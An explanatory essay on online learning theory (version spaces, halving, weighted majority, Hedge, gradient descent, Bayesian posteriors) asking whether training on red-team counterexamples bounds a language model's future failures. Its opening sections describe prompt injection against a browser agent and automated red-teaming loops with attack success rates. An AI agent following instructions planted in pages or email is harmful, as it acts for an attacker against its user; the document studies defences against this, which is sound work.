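# Hypothesis elimination and gradient updates as models of training on a counterexample

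## What are the two pictures of learning from a failure?

Hypothesis elimination and gradient updating are two accounts of how a learning system changes after somebody shows it a mistake. The first comes from the learning theory of the 1970s and 1980s. The learner starts with a set of candidate rules and, at every mistake, permanently discards every rule that would have made it. The second account describes neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. A network has one large collection of numbers instead of a set of rules, and training adjusts those numbers slightly in response to a mistake.

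Under certain assumptions, a learner that eliminates hypotheses can make only a limited number of mistakes in total. Gradient updating does not obviously share this guarantee. Whether it has a similar one matters for AI safety, because developers repair language models by training them on their failures and want to know whether the failures will eventually stop.

### The loop of testing and training

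Developers repair a model in a loop. Testers look for an input on which the current model behaves wrongly. This is called red-teaming, and other AI models now do much of it. The input, together with the right behaviour, is a *counterexample*. Developers then train the model to behave correctly on that input (a *correction*), and the testers start again on the corrected model.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a loop for a browser agent, a model that reads web pages and email and acts on the user's behalf. The failures are prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in a page or message and that the agent follows instead of the user's. OpenAI trained a second model to produce these attacks, and it trains new versions of the agent, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed. According to OpenAI's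 *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company has used automated attackers in training every production model since GPT-5.3. One family of attacks worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into rounds. In each round, three red-teaming methods attack the current model. The system collects the successful attacks, tries several ways of training on them, and promotes the version with the largest safety gain, provided that it still follows instructions and does not refuse too many harmless requests. The promoted version becomes the target of the next round. Safety established for one version may not carry over to the next, so the training mix can also include examples from earlier safety training.

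On the four models tested, one to three rounds produced an acceptable update, and then the loop stopped because no further candidate passed the checks, even though some attacks still worked. X-Teaming, a method never used in the training, succeeded against the final models in 17% to 43% of cases. OpenAI doesn't expect its own loop to finish either, since it thinks attackers will keep adapting and prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

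### Learning by elimination

Online learning is a setting in learning theory that looks much like this loop. Littlestone's *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988) describes it as a series of trials. In each trial, the learner receives an input, predicts the answer, finds out whether it was right, and may then change how it predicts. Shalev-Shwartz's *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (2012) gives the example of a learner that uses each day's weather measurements to predict whether it will rain the next day, then finds out whether it did. Every wrong prediction counts as a *mistake*, since there is no separate training period.

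The learner uses a *hypothesis class*, a fixed set of input-output rules, to make its predictions. The problem is *realizable* if some rule in the class is right on every example. Shalev-Shwartz calls realizability a rather strong assumption, but without some restriction we couldn't prove any limit on the learner's mistakes, because an adversary could keep asking the same question, wait for each answer, and declare the opposite correct.

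A *mistake bound* is a limit on the total number of errors that a learner makes over any sequence of examples. The sequence can be arbitrarily long, and an adversary who knows the learner's method may choose both the inputs and their order. The bound doesn't specify when the mistakes will happen. As Littlestone notes, the adversary can repeat one input as often as it likes before presenting others that the learner does not yet know how to answer, so a long run without mistakes doesn't show that the learner will make no more.

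The *version space* is the set of all hypotheses in the class that agree with every labelled example so far. Mitchell (1977) introduced the idea in *Version Spaces* for use in a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The program removed each candidate rule as soon as it conflicted with a new example.

For example, suppose a filter must pass or block messages, each with a risk score from 1 to 7. The class contains rules 1 to 8, and rule *j* passes exactly the messages with scores below *j*. So rule 1 blocks everything and rule 8 passes everything. Rule 4 is the right one, and the learner starts with rule 8.

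The filter passes a message with score 6 that it should have blocked. Rules 7 and 8 would both have passed it, so the learner eliminates them. It picks rule 3 from the remaining six, and the filter then blocks a message with score 3 that it should have passed. This eliminates rules 1, 2 and 3. Rules 4, 5 and 6 remain, and all of them are right about both messages. Each mistake eliminates at least one rule and rule 4 is never eliminated, so the learner can make at most seven mistakes, or three if it lets the surviving rules vote.

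The learner did not have to keep the two messages, because the list of surviving rules records what it learned from them. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (Sharma and Murthy, 2019) uses a version of the protocol in which the learner must discard each input after answering.

Littlestone also considers a learner that sees only counterexamples, a setting from Dana Angluin's 1987 work. The learner proposes a rule. If the rule is wrong on some input, the learner receives such an input and has to propose another rule. Littlestone shows that learners can be converted between the two settings. A learner that makes at most *M* mistakes becomes one that needs at most *M* + 1 proposals.

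This setting is the closer match to red-teaming. If a mistake bound of *M* held there, testers could succeed at most *M* times. If they also found a failure whenever one existed, their first unsuccessful search would mean that the model was right on every input. Real testers miss some failures, so in practice only the limit of *M* successes would hold, but that would still be much more than anyone can now guarantee.

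### Learning by small adjustments

A neural network computes its output from its input by a long chain of arithmetic. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and a large language model has billions of them. To train the network, developers choose a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones on a set of examples, and look for weights that make the loss small.

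They usually look by gradient descent, a method that *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces back to Cauchy in the mid-1800s. Training starts from random weights. The computer works out the gradient of the loss, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. It then moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats:

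θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights before the step, θ′ for the weights after it, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient. The learning rate η scales the step. One such step is a *gradient update*. *Fine-tuning* applies further gradient updates to an already trained model, using a new and usually much smaller set of examples. When developers correct a language model, they typically fine-tune it on a batch of counterexamples, which takes many gradient updates.

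Gradient training ends with one setting of the weights. It keeps no list of the settings that the counterexamples have ruled out, although one could define such a list in principle. *Active online learning in the binary perceptron problem* (2019) does so for the perceptron, a single-layer network, in the special case where each weight can take only two values. The version space is the set of all weight settings that satisfy every example so far, and a well-chosen new example removes half of them. A desktop computer can hold the whole set in memory for small enough perceptrons. But each additional weight doubles the initial number of settings, and such a list is infeasible for a language model.

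The corresponding set for a network under repair is the *joint solution set*, the weight settings that satisfy every correction made so far. This set is well defined even when nobody can write it down, but an update computed only from the newest counterexamples has no term that keeps the weights inside the set.

The filter can be rebuilt with a single weight to show this. The weight is a threshold θ, and the filter passes every score below it. The loss on a message is the distance from θ to the nearest whole number at which the filter is right. Whenever the filter is wrong, this loss has a slope of one, so an update moves θ by exactly the learning rate. In this example, the learning rate is 5 and θ starts at 8.

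The message with score 6 arrives, the filter wrongly passes it, and the update lowers the threshold to 3. Then the message with score 3 arrives, the filter wrongly blocks it, and the update raises the threshold back to 8. These two messages cut the elimination learner's eight rules to three, but they return the one-weight filter to where it started. If the two messages keep alternating, the filter will be wrong every time, even though there is a threshold that would classify both correctly.

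A gradient learner can have a mistake bound even though it keeps no record of refuted thresholds. With a learning rate of 1, the same filter steps down from 8 to 4, makes at most four mistakes on the way, and stays there. Hypothesis elimination has a bound because each mistake removes hypotheses from a finite set and nothing restores them. A gradient learner needs a different reason for a bound. One exists for a single weight and a well-chosen step, but it is much less clear whether one exists for billions of weights that all inputs share.

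The same contrast appears in recent engineering work. *ANNEAL* (2026) describes a system that repairs language-model agents by editing explicit descriptions of their tools and operations. The paper calls the stored edits a "structural ratchet" because once a valid edit is in place, that failure is hard to repeat unless somebody rolls the edit back or something changes upstream. Fine-tuning, it says, risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of behaviour learned earlier. This is a practical risk for safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) warns that later fine-tuning can degrade safety even when the new data are benign, and *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) compared three strategies for adding safety fixes in sequence and found that none kept all the earlier fixes.

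A mistake bound requires every failure to produce lasting progress. What remains of the bound when a later update can undo that progress? The comparison assumes throughout that the labels are correct and that the target is fixed and within the learner's reach, to isolate the effect of the update rule.

### Now, for good, and on similar inputs

"The model learned from the failure" can mean several things. It can mean that the model now gets that input right, which a developer can check by running the input again. It can mean that the model will keep getting it right, whatever training comes later. Or it can mean that the model also gets similar inputs right, including ones no tester has tried.

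A filter can generalize from a correction without retaining it, or the reverse. After its first update, the one-weight filter with the large step was right about score 6 and also about score 7, which it had never seen, but the improvement lasted only until the next correction. A filter that looks up answers in a table of corrected scores stays right about every score in the table but doesn't improve on any others.

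The table does have a mistake bound of seven, one for each possible score. For a language model, the analogous bound would be the number of possible prompts, which is too large to be useful. Permanent corrections are enough to guarantee a bound, but the learner must also generalize for the bound to be small. The elimination learner's corrections are permanent because of its update rule, and they generalize because of its hypothesis class, in which every rule that blocks a score of 6 also blocks a score of 7.

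Published results on safety training are mostly about similar inputs. Zheng and colleagues distinguish resistance to known threats from resilience to unforeseen ones. For resilience, they report that X-Teaming's average success rate across the four models fell from 86% to 31%, which is good evidence of generalization. They also test for lasting improvement, using a separate benchmark to check whether existing defences survive, and attack success rates there also fell or held steady. But these rates are calculated over whole sets of attacks, as is the safety gain that decides which version their system promotes. A rate can fall even when an input corrected in an earlier round starts to fail again. Checking whether a particular correction has lasted requires retesting the input that prompted it.

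## Why does eliminating hypotheses limit the number of mistakes?

Elimination limits mistakes because each mistake eliminates at least one hypothesis from a finite set. The limit depends on how the learner makes predictions from the remaining hypotheses.

### Candidate elimination

*Candidate elimination* is Mitchell's procedure for tracking which hypotheses remain. The version space V starts out equal to the hypothesis class H. After each example, the procedure removes the hypotheses in V that conflict with that example, even if the learner answered it correctly. It never has to backtrack.

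If some rules are more general than others, a program can store only the most general and most specific survivors instead of all of V, because every rule between them also survives. The message filter from the previous section, in which rule *k* blocks every score from *k* upward, is a simple case. Rule 1 is the most general because it blocks the most, and rule 8 is the most specific because it blocks nothing.

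The two messages in the earlier example left rules 4, 5 and 6. The program needs to store only 4 and 6, the most general and most specific of these rules. All three rules give the same answer for every score except 4 and 5, so the filter can still be wrong only about those two scores.

Candidate elimination determines which rules survive. The learner still needs a way to answer when the survivors disagree.

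### Following one surviving rule

A *consistent learner* picks any surviving hypothesis and gives that hypothesis's answer. If the problem is realizable, the learner makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes.

To prove this, let h* be the correct hypothesis. It agrees with every example, so elimination never removes it. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, the hypothesis it was using gave the wrong answer, so elimination removes at least that hypothesis. V starts with |H| members and always keeps h*, so the learner makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes.

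For the eight filter rules the bound is seven, and a learner that always picks the smallest surviving *k* can reach it. Suppose that rule 8 is right, so the filter should pass everything. The adversary first sends score 1. Only rule 1 wrongly blocks it, so the learner's mistake eliminates only that rule. The learner moves to rule 2, the adversary sends score 2, and the second mistake eliminates only rule 2. This continues up to score 7, so the learner makes seven mistakes before it reaches rule 8. If the adversary had sent score 7 first, rules 1 to 7 would all have wrongly blocked it, and a single mistake would have eliminated them.

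Picking a survivor at random gives a much better bound. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning*, proves that such a learner makes at most ln |H| mistakes on average, which is about 2.1 for eight rules. If a fraction α of the survivors is right about the next input, the learner errs with probability 1 − α, and the example shrinks V to α times its size. So an example that is likely to cause a mistake also removes many rules. Since h* survives, the product of all the α's is at least 1/|H|. Each α is at most e^−(1−α), so the error probabilities add up to at most ln |H|. The argument requires the adversary to choose each input before the learner picks a rule.

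### Letting the survivors vote

The *halving algorithm* gives the answer that the majority of V gives. It makes at most log₂ |H| mistakes. Littlestone's proof is short. If the majority is wrong, then at least half of the survivors are wrong, and elimination removes all of them. After M mistakes, V has at most |H| / 2^M members. It still contains h*, so

1 ≤ |V| ≤ |H| / 2^M, and therefore M ≤ log₂ |H|.

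Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, describes the same strategy for a learner that sees only counterexamples, and traces the result to work by Barzdin and Freivald in 1972. For a class of a million rules, the strategy lowers the bound from the consistent learner's 999,999 mistakes to 19.

For the eight filter rules, the maximum number of mistakes falls from seven to three. Suppose that rule 8 is right and that the filter blocks a message when the vote is tied. On score 4, rules 1 to 4 block and rules 5 to 8 pass, so the filter wrongly blocks the message and rules 1 to 4 are eliminated. It makes a second mistake on score 6, which splits the remaining four rules evenly, and a third on score 7, which splits the last two and leaves only rule 8. On the sequence where the consistent learner made seven mistakes, halving makes only one. At each score up to 6, only one surviving rule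 blocks the message, so the majority correctly passes it. The first tie comes at score 7, where the filter wrongly blocks.

No deterministic learner (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee fewer than three mistakes here. The adversary can start with score 4, say the learner's answer is wrong, and then do the same with the middle of the remaining range. Each correction leaves half of the remaining rules, so after three mistakes a rule still fits all the corrections.

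Halving is not always optimal, because it uses only the number of remaining rules and not how hard they are to tell apart. Littlestone gives a class of nine rules in which five answer "no" on a certain input and four answer "yes". If the five remain, a good learner makes at most one more mistake, but if the four remain, it may make two. Halving predicts "no" because most of the rules do, and can make three mistakes in total, while a good learner that predicts "yes" makes at most two.

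The lowest limit on mistakes that any deterministic learner can guarantee is the *Littlestone dimension* of the hypothesis class. This is the largest number *d* for which an adversary can plan *d* questions, each depending on the answers so far, so that every possible sequence of answers fits some hypothesis in the class. A learner makes at most *d* mistakes if it always gives the answer whose remaining hypotheses have the larger Littlestone dimension.

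The dimension is at most log₂ |H| for a finite class, but it can be infinite for an infinite class, even when the rules are simple. *Online Learning* (Sutherland and Hu, 2025) shows this for a threshold that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The adversary can keep asking about the midpoint of the remaining interval forever, and the learner can be wrong every time.

### Which properties the proofs use

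Elimination has four useful properties. The learner never repeats a past mistake, because every surviving hypothesis is right about every past example. The version space never grows. The order of the examples does not affect which hypotheses survive, since a hypothesis survives exactly when it agrees with all of them. Finally, the size of the version space measures progress. If *n* hypotheses survive, a consistent learner can make at most *n* − 1 more mistakes, and halving can make at most log₂ *n*. When only rules 4, 5 and 6 are left, the consistent learner can make at most two more mistakes and halving at most one.

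Both proofs rely on the shrinking set of remaining hypotheses and on its size, because they need a quantity that falls with every mistake, never rises and has a lower limit. Eliminated hypotheses never return, so the learner cannot repeat a past mistake as long as it predicts from the remaining ones. If it did repeat one, the limit on mistakes would no longer hold, because the hypotheses that were wrong about that input would already be gone and the new mistake would eliminate nothing.

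Neither proof uses the order of the examples, and the learner can get an example wrong after answering it correctly. Littlestone notes that the halving bound still holds if the algorithm removes hypotheses only after mistakes. In the filter, suppose that rule 5 is right and score 5 arrives first. Five of the eight rules block it, so the filter correctly blocks it and removes nothing. Then score 4 arrives and the vote is tied. The filter wrongly blocks the message, then removes rules 1 to 4. When score 5 arrives again, only rule 5 blocks it and rules 6 to 8 outvote it, so the filter passes a message that it blocked before.

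This is the filter's second mistake, so the total is still within the bound of three. The order of the scores now matters too. After score 5 and then score 4, four rules were left. If score 4 had come first, the filter would have made a mistake on score 5 as well, and only rule 5 would have been left.

This version of halving is closer to safety training, where developers concentrate on failures. It may later fail on an example it initially got right, but once corrected on an example, it never gets that example wrong again. For the same argument to limit the number of mistakes in gradient training, every correction would have to reduce some quantity that later updates could not restore.

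The proofs also need correct labels. One wrong label can remove h*, and the learner can't restore it. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (Tiwari, Gray and colleagues, 2026) tested elimination with some wrong labels, and it lost the right hypothesis in every run. Learners that only reduce the weight of a contradicted hypothesis can recover from such errors.

### Deploying one rule instead of a vote

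The halving bound also assumes that the learner can use the majority vote as its rule. This is easy for the filter, because a majority vote among threshold rules is always another threshold rule. In other classes, the vote may not match any hypothesis in the class.

Suppose only one of many messages is harmful, and each rule blocks exactly one message. The majority vote blocks nothing, so the only possible counterexample is the harmful message. That identifies the right rule, so halving makes at most one mistake. But Angluin shows that if the learner must propose a rule from the class, an adversary can force *n* − 1 wrong proposals, where *n* is the number of rules. Whenever the learner proposes blocking a message, the adversary replies that this message is harmless, which eliminates only one rule. Picking rules at random no longer gives a logarithmic bound, because the adversary sees the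 proposed rule before choosing the counterexample.

Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) apply this setting to deployed models that developers revise after user feedback in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*. They argue that developers usually update the parameters of a fixed architecture, which amounts to choosing another rule from the same class. A developer deploys one network and cannot collect predictions from every network that fits the past corrections.

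The learner needs many rounds only if the adversary always chooses the less informative counterexample. A wrong proposal disagrees with the right rule about two messages, a harmless one that it blocks and a harmful one that it lets through. If the counterexample is picked at random from these two, the learner has a one-in-two chance of finding the right rule in each round.

Braverman and colleagues generalize this to any finite class. They require that swapping the proposed rule and the right rule would not change the choice of counterexample. On average, a suitable learner then needs a number of rounds at most proportional to the Littlestone dimension. Red-teaming doesn't generally meet this requirement. For example, testers who look only for harmful requests that the model answers will never report a harmless request that it refuses.

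### The cost of the list

Angluin considers an explicit list of surviving hypotheses infeasible for most domains. A yes-or-no classifier with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings. Even if a computer could hold the list, the halving bound would be 16 billion mistakes, and the consistent learner's bound would be a number with almost five billion digits.

These figures may greatly overstate the difficulty, because many settings can compute the same function and only distinct functions count toward the bound. Tiwari and colleagues give an example from logic programming in which 2^40 possible sets of rules lead to only 4,104 different sets of conclusions. This lowers the halving bound from 40 mistakes to 12.

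For some classes, a program can compute the majority vote without listing the hypotheses. Angluin shows this for formulas that join short clauses with "and". The program starts with the formula that contains every possible clause. When this formula rejects an input it should accept, the program deletes every clause that is false on that input. The resulting formula always gives the majority answer. If an input satisfies every remaining clause, all the surviving formulas accept it. If it violates a remaining clause, adding that clause to any surviving formula that accepts the input gives a different surviving formula that rejects it, so at least half of the surviving formulas reject it.

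Even when a class has helpful structure, making fewer mistakes can require more computation. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (Bressan, Esposito and Thiessen, 2024) studies rules that divide the points of a network into two connected parts. Halving has the better mistake bound, but its running time grows exponentially with the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to one another. Bressan et al. get a slightly worse bound in polynomial time with Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, which adjusts numerical weights and keeps no list of hypotheses.

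A consistent learner can also do without the list if it stores the past examples, which takes more memory as they accumulate, and searches for any rule that fits them all. But this search can be hard. Bressan and colleagues do it in polynomial time for their class, but for a closely related class of network divisions, even deciding whether any rule fits the examples is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

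## What changes when contradicted hypotheses are only down-weighted?

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) makes the learner robust to wrong labels by giving each hypothesis a weighted vote and reducing its weight when it errs. The learner still has a mistake bound, but individual corrections are no longer permanent.

### The weighted majority algorithm

Each of the *N* hypotheses starts with a weight of 1. For every input, the learner adds up the weights of the hypotheses that give each answer and chooses the answer with the larger total. If that answer is wrong, the learner multiplies the weight of every hypothesis that gave it by a fixed factor *b*, where 0 ≤ *b* < 1.

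The proof of the bound follows the total weight W, which starts at *N*. When the learner errs, the hypotheses that gave the wrong answer hold at least half of W. They keep only a fraction *b* of their weight, so W falls to at most (1 + b)/2 times its previous value. After M mistakes,

W ≤ N ((1 + b)/2)^M.

Let *m* be the number of errors that the best hypothesis makes. The learner has multiplied its weight by *b* at most *m* times, so that weight is still at least b^m. It can't exceed the total, so

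b^m ≤ N ((1 + b)/2)^M, and therefore M ≤ (m ln(1/b) + ln N) / ln(2/(1 + b)).

Setting *b* = 0 recovers halving. The bound is then log₂ N if the best hypothesis makes no mistakes (*m* = 0). If it makes even one, ln(1/*b*) is infinite and the formula gives no bound.

For the message filter with eight rules, the formula allows the following numbers of mistakes:

| Factor *b* | *m* = 0 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 10 | *m* = 100 |
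|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (halving) | 3 | no bound | no bound | no bound |
| 0.1 | 3 | 7 | 41 | 388 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 9 | 31 | 248 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 42 | 61 | 245 |

If one rule is perfect, setting *b* = 1/2 raises the bound from three mistakes to seven. If the best rule errs once, the bound rises only to nine. A small *b* works well if the best rule rarely errs. As *b* approaches 1, the number of mistakes that each error by the best rule adds to the bound falls toward two, but the ln N term grows without limit.

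In general, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than two mistakes for each mistake the best rule makes. Suppose one rule always blocks and another always passes. An adversary can make the learner wrong every time, while the better of the two rules is wrong at most half the time. Sharma and Murthy propose hybrids of weighted majority with halving and with a consistent learner, for settings where most sequences are realizable.

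### Recovering from a wrong label

Suppose rule 4 is right, *b* is 1/2, and the filter blocks on a tie. A message with score 4 arrives first. Rules 1 to 4 block it and rules 5 to 8 pass it, so the filter correctly blocks it. But somebody has mislabelled it as harmless, so the learner halves the weights of rules 1 to 4, whereas the halving algorithm would have removed them permanently.

The same message then arrives with the correct label. Rules 5 to 8 now outvote the others by 4 to 2, so the filter wrongly passes it, and the learner halves their weights too. All eight rules now have a weight of 1/2, so the wrong label no longer affects the vote. Littlestone and Warmuth keep *b* above 0 so that later evidence can reverse a bad update in this way. The learner also reaches the right answer more slowly as a result.

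A hypothesis that has lost most of its weight can take a long time to recover. At *b* = 1/2, twenty penalties leave it with less than a millionth of its original weight. This matters if the right answers change over time and a hypothesis that used to be poor becomes the best one. Littlestone and Warmuth describe a variant for this case that stops lowering any weight below a fixed fraction of the average. Each change of target then adds a number of mistakes proportional to log N.

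### A mistake bound without permanent corrections

Weighted majority can also lose good corrections, even when every label is right and one hypothesis is perfect. For example, a larger filter could have scores from 1 to 15 and sixteen rules, where rule 10 is right and *b* is 1/2.

When a message with score 9 arrives, rules 1 to 9 outvote the rest by 9 to 7, so the filter wrongly blocks it. The learner halves the weights of those nine rules. They now have 4.5 votes against 7, so the filter passes score 9. A message with score 10 arrives next. Rules 1 to 10 vote to block it with 5.5 votes, but rules 11 to 16 have 6, so the filter wrongly passes it. The learner halves the weights of rules 11 to 16. When another message with score 9 arrives, there are 4.5 votes for blocking and only 4 for passing, so the filter wrongly blocks it again.

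One update may not be enough to correct the answer that prompted it. In the eight-rule filter, if rule 8 is right and a message with score 7 arrives, the other seven rules outweigh rule 8 by 7 to 1. Successive updates halve their total to 3.5, 1.75 and 0.875 while rule 8 stays at 1, so the filter gets the same message wrong three times before it gets it right.

The bound still holds because the total weight divided by the weight of the best hypothesis measures progress, and this ratio can't go below 1. In the sixteen-rule example, the ratio starts at 16 and falls to 11.5, 8.5 and 6.25 over the three mistakes, including the repeated one. After the third mistake, the filter is right about every score.

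Only an error by the best hypothesis can raise the ratio, and by at most a factor of 1/b. In the wrong-label example, the ratio went from 8 to 12 and back to 8, so the learner made two mistakes without net progress. The *m* ln(1/b) term in the bound accounts for such setbacks. A mistake bound can therefore hold even when corrections are lost, as long as each mistake still reduces some quantity by a minimum amount and something limits how often that quantity can rise.

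The drawback of down-weighting is that the learner must keep a weight for every hypothesis and run every hypothesis on every input. Littlestone and Warmuth point out that computation grows linearly with the number of hypotheses, even though the number of mistakes grows only logarithmically.

### From mistakes to regret

Littlestone and Warmuth also analyse a randomized version, which follows one hypothesis picked with probability proportional to its weight. Suitable weight updates can bring its expected long-run mistake rate as close as desired to that of the best hypothesis, which removes the factor of two.

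*Hedge* extends this to losses that can be any number from 0 to 1. In each round, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the hypothesis's loss in that round and η is a learning rate. Methods that multiply weights in this way are called *multiplicative weights* methods.

The usual measure of success for such learners is *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed hypothesis in hindsight. A regret bound holds even when every hypothesis is sometimes wrong, unlike a mistake bound that assumes a perfect hypothesis exists.

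### Online gradient descent

Regret bounds also exist for learners that adjust a point in space instead of keeping a list of hypotheses. In *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, Zinkevich (2003) considers a learner that must choose a point from a known convex set before it sees that round's convex cost function. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and a function is convex if its graph never goes below any of its tangents.

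In *online gradient descent*, the learner takes a gradient step on the latest loss. If the step leaves the permitted set, the learner moves to the nearest point inside it. *Logarithmic Regret Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, Agarwal and Kale, 2007) credits Zinkevich with proving that the regret after T rounds is at most of order √T for any sequence of convex losses with bounded gradients.

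The proof follows the squared distance between the current point θₜ and the best fixed point *u*. If gₜ is the gradient of the latest loss at θₜ, then

‖θₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖θₜ − u‖² − 2η gₜ·(θₜ − u) + η²‖gₜ‖².

Because the loss is convex, gₜ·(θₜ − u) is at least as large as the extra loss that the learner suffers compared with *u*. A round with a large extra loss therefore pulls the point towards *u*, except for the last term, which allows for overshooting. If no two permitted points are more than D apart and no gradient is longer than G, adding up all T rounds gives

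regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

With a learning rate of D/(G√T), total regret is at most DG√T, so the average regret per round is at most DG/√T, which approaches zero as T grows.

This bound is weaker than a mistake bound. Even if *u* has no loss, it allows the learner's total loss to grow with √T. It also limits loss rather than mistakes, and a wrong answer may have very little loss. The perceptron has a finite mistake bound, but the proof needs a further assumption about the data.

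The bound also depends on the learning rate. The filter with one adjustable threshold has a convex loss with G = 1, and its threshold can range from 1 to 8, so D = 7. With a learning rate of 5, the threshold alternated forever between 8 and 3, with losses of 2 and 1. This is consistent with the regret bound, because the bound's second term grows by 2.5 every round. For 100 rounds, the formula gives a learning rate of 0.7. The threshold then falls from 8 to 7.3, 6.6 and 5.9, and after those three mistakes the filter classifies both messages correctly.

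### One scheme with two notions of distance

Multiplicative weights and gradient descent look quite different, since one multiplies and the other subtracts. Orabona (2026), in *Online Learning: A Modern Introduction Using Convex Optimization*, presents both as cases of *mirror descent*. The first step is to rewrite the gradient update as a small optimization problem, in which the new point is the θ that minimizes

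gₜ·θ + (1/(2η)) ‖θ − θₜ‖².

The first term is lower where the gradient predicts a lower loss, and the second is lower closer to the current point. Mirror descent keeps the first term but can replace half the squared distance with another measure from a family called Bregman divergences.

Suppose the point is a probability distribution over *N* hypotheses, with current probabilities qᵢ and losses ℓᵢ. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), is one such measure of how far a new distribution *p* is from *q*. The new distribution then minimizes

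Σ pᵢℓᵢ + (1/η) Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

Setting the derivatives to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, makes each pᵢ proportional to qᵢ e^(−ηℓᵢ), which is the Hedge update. If an error has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, the factor e^(−η) equals *b*, so *b* = 1/2 corresponds to η = ln 2.

The choice of distance affects the regret bound. Orabona proves a general bound for mirror descent that covers both Hedge and gradient descent. With N hypotheses, T rounds, equal starting probabilities and losses between 0 and 1, Hedge's regret is at most √(2T ln N). The bound for gradient descent on the same probabilities is about √(NT). For a million hypotheses, the bounds are about 5.3√T for Hedge and 1,000√T for gradient descent.

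The two updates also treat a weight of zero differently. Suppose that rules 1 to 4 of the eight-rule filter keep making the same error. With *b* = 1/2, Hedge lowers each of their probabilities from 1/8 to 1/12, 1/20 and 1/36, but never to zero. Gradient steps that start with the same drop to 1/12 then lower it to 1/24 and 0. If rules 5 to 8 err next, another gradient step raises rules 1 to 4 from 0 back to 1/24. Hedge can't raise a weight from zero because it updates by multiplication, so elimination is permanent when *b* = 0.

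### Is gradient descent "soft elimination"?

When the parameters are weights on hypotheses, it is fair to conclude from mirror descent that gradient descent is a soft form of elimination, which lowers the weights of contradicted hypotheses without discarding them. The loss is then Σ pᵢℓᵢ, where pᵢ is the stored weight on hypothesis i and ℓᵢ is that hypothesis's loss on the new example. The gradient with respect to the weights is the list of losses ℓᵢ, so each update uses every hypothesis's own performance on the example.

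In a neural network, by contrast, one complete setting of the weights is one hypothesis, and a gradient update replaces it with a nearby one. The update does not score the other settings on the counterexample or keep a reduced score for the old one.

A developer could still apply the weighted majority algorithm to ten separately trained networks, since Littlestone and Warmuth allow any prediction algorithms in the pool. That would be soft elimination among ten hypotheses, and the developer would have to run all ten networks.

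A better argument for the claim is that Orabona also treats online gradient descent as an instance of a weighted average algorithm. The algorithm starts with a bell-shaped distribution of weights over parameter settings, centred on the starting point, with variance η in every direction. After each example, it multiplies the weight of every setting θ by e^(−gₜ·θ), where gₜ is the gradient. This moves the centre of the distribution by exactly −ηgₜ, which is the gradient update. Gradient descent can therefore follow the average of infinitely many weighted settings by storing a single point.

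But the scores in this cloud come from the tangent to the loss at the current point, not from the alternatives' actual losses, and they can cancel. In the threshold filter with a learning rate of 5, the first message multiplies the weights by e^(−θ) and the second multiplies them by e^(θ), so the cloud ends up where it started. Under the actual losses, a threshold of 5, which is right about both messages, would have scored better than 8 or 3, which are each wrong about one. The cloud also keeps the same width however many examples arrive, whereas a version space can narrow.

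Convexity limits the harm from using tangents. A convex loss is never below its tangent, so the straight-line score never overstates how much worse an alternative is. The regret proof relies on this property. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights, so a gradient at one setting of the weights doesn't guarantee anything about the loss at distant settings.

Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, shows that if the only assumption is a limit on how fast a function can change, the number of evaluations needed to find a near-minimum can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of variables. With ten distinguishable levels per variable, a hundred variables can require 10^100 evaluations. Chewi adds that non-convex optimization often succeeds anyway. Gradient training can therefore find good weights for a network, but the regret bound for convex losses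 does not explain why or limit the network's future failures.

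## How does a Bayesian posterior differ from a single trained model?

Bayesian learning, like weighted majority, keeps a weight for every hypothesis, but its penalty for an error follows from an assumption about how often labels are wrong. The learner starts with a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. After each example, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis gave the observed label, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The new probabilities are the *posterior*. Ordinary training of a neural network instead produces a *point estimate*, a single setting of the network's weights.

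### The posterior and the version space

If each hypothesis is a definite rule and every label is right, the multiplier is always 1 or 0, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the version space. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) applies this definition to neural networks. Its prior is the probability that a network with random weights computes a given function, and its posterior keeps only the functions that fit all the training data.

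In the message filter, the eight rules start with a probability of 1/8 each. The messages with scores 6 and 3 leave rules 4, 5 and 6 with 1/3 each. Only rule 4 blocks a score of 4, so the probability that the filter should block it is 1/3, compared with 2/3 for a score of 5. Under a uniform prior, a learner that gives the more probable answer takes a majority vote of the remaining rules, which is the halving algorithm. Under any prior, each mistake removes at least half of the remaining prior weight, while the right rule keeps its weight *w*. The learner therefore makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, which equals log₂ |H| when the prior is uniform.

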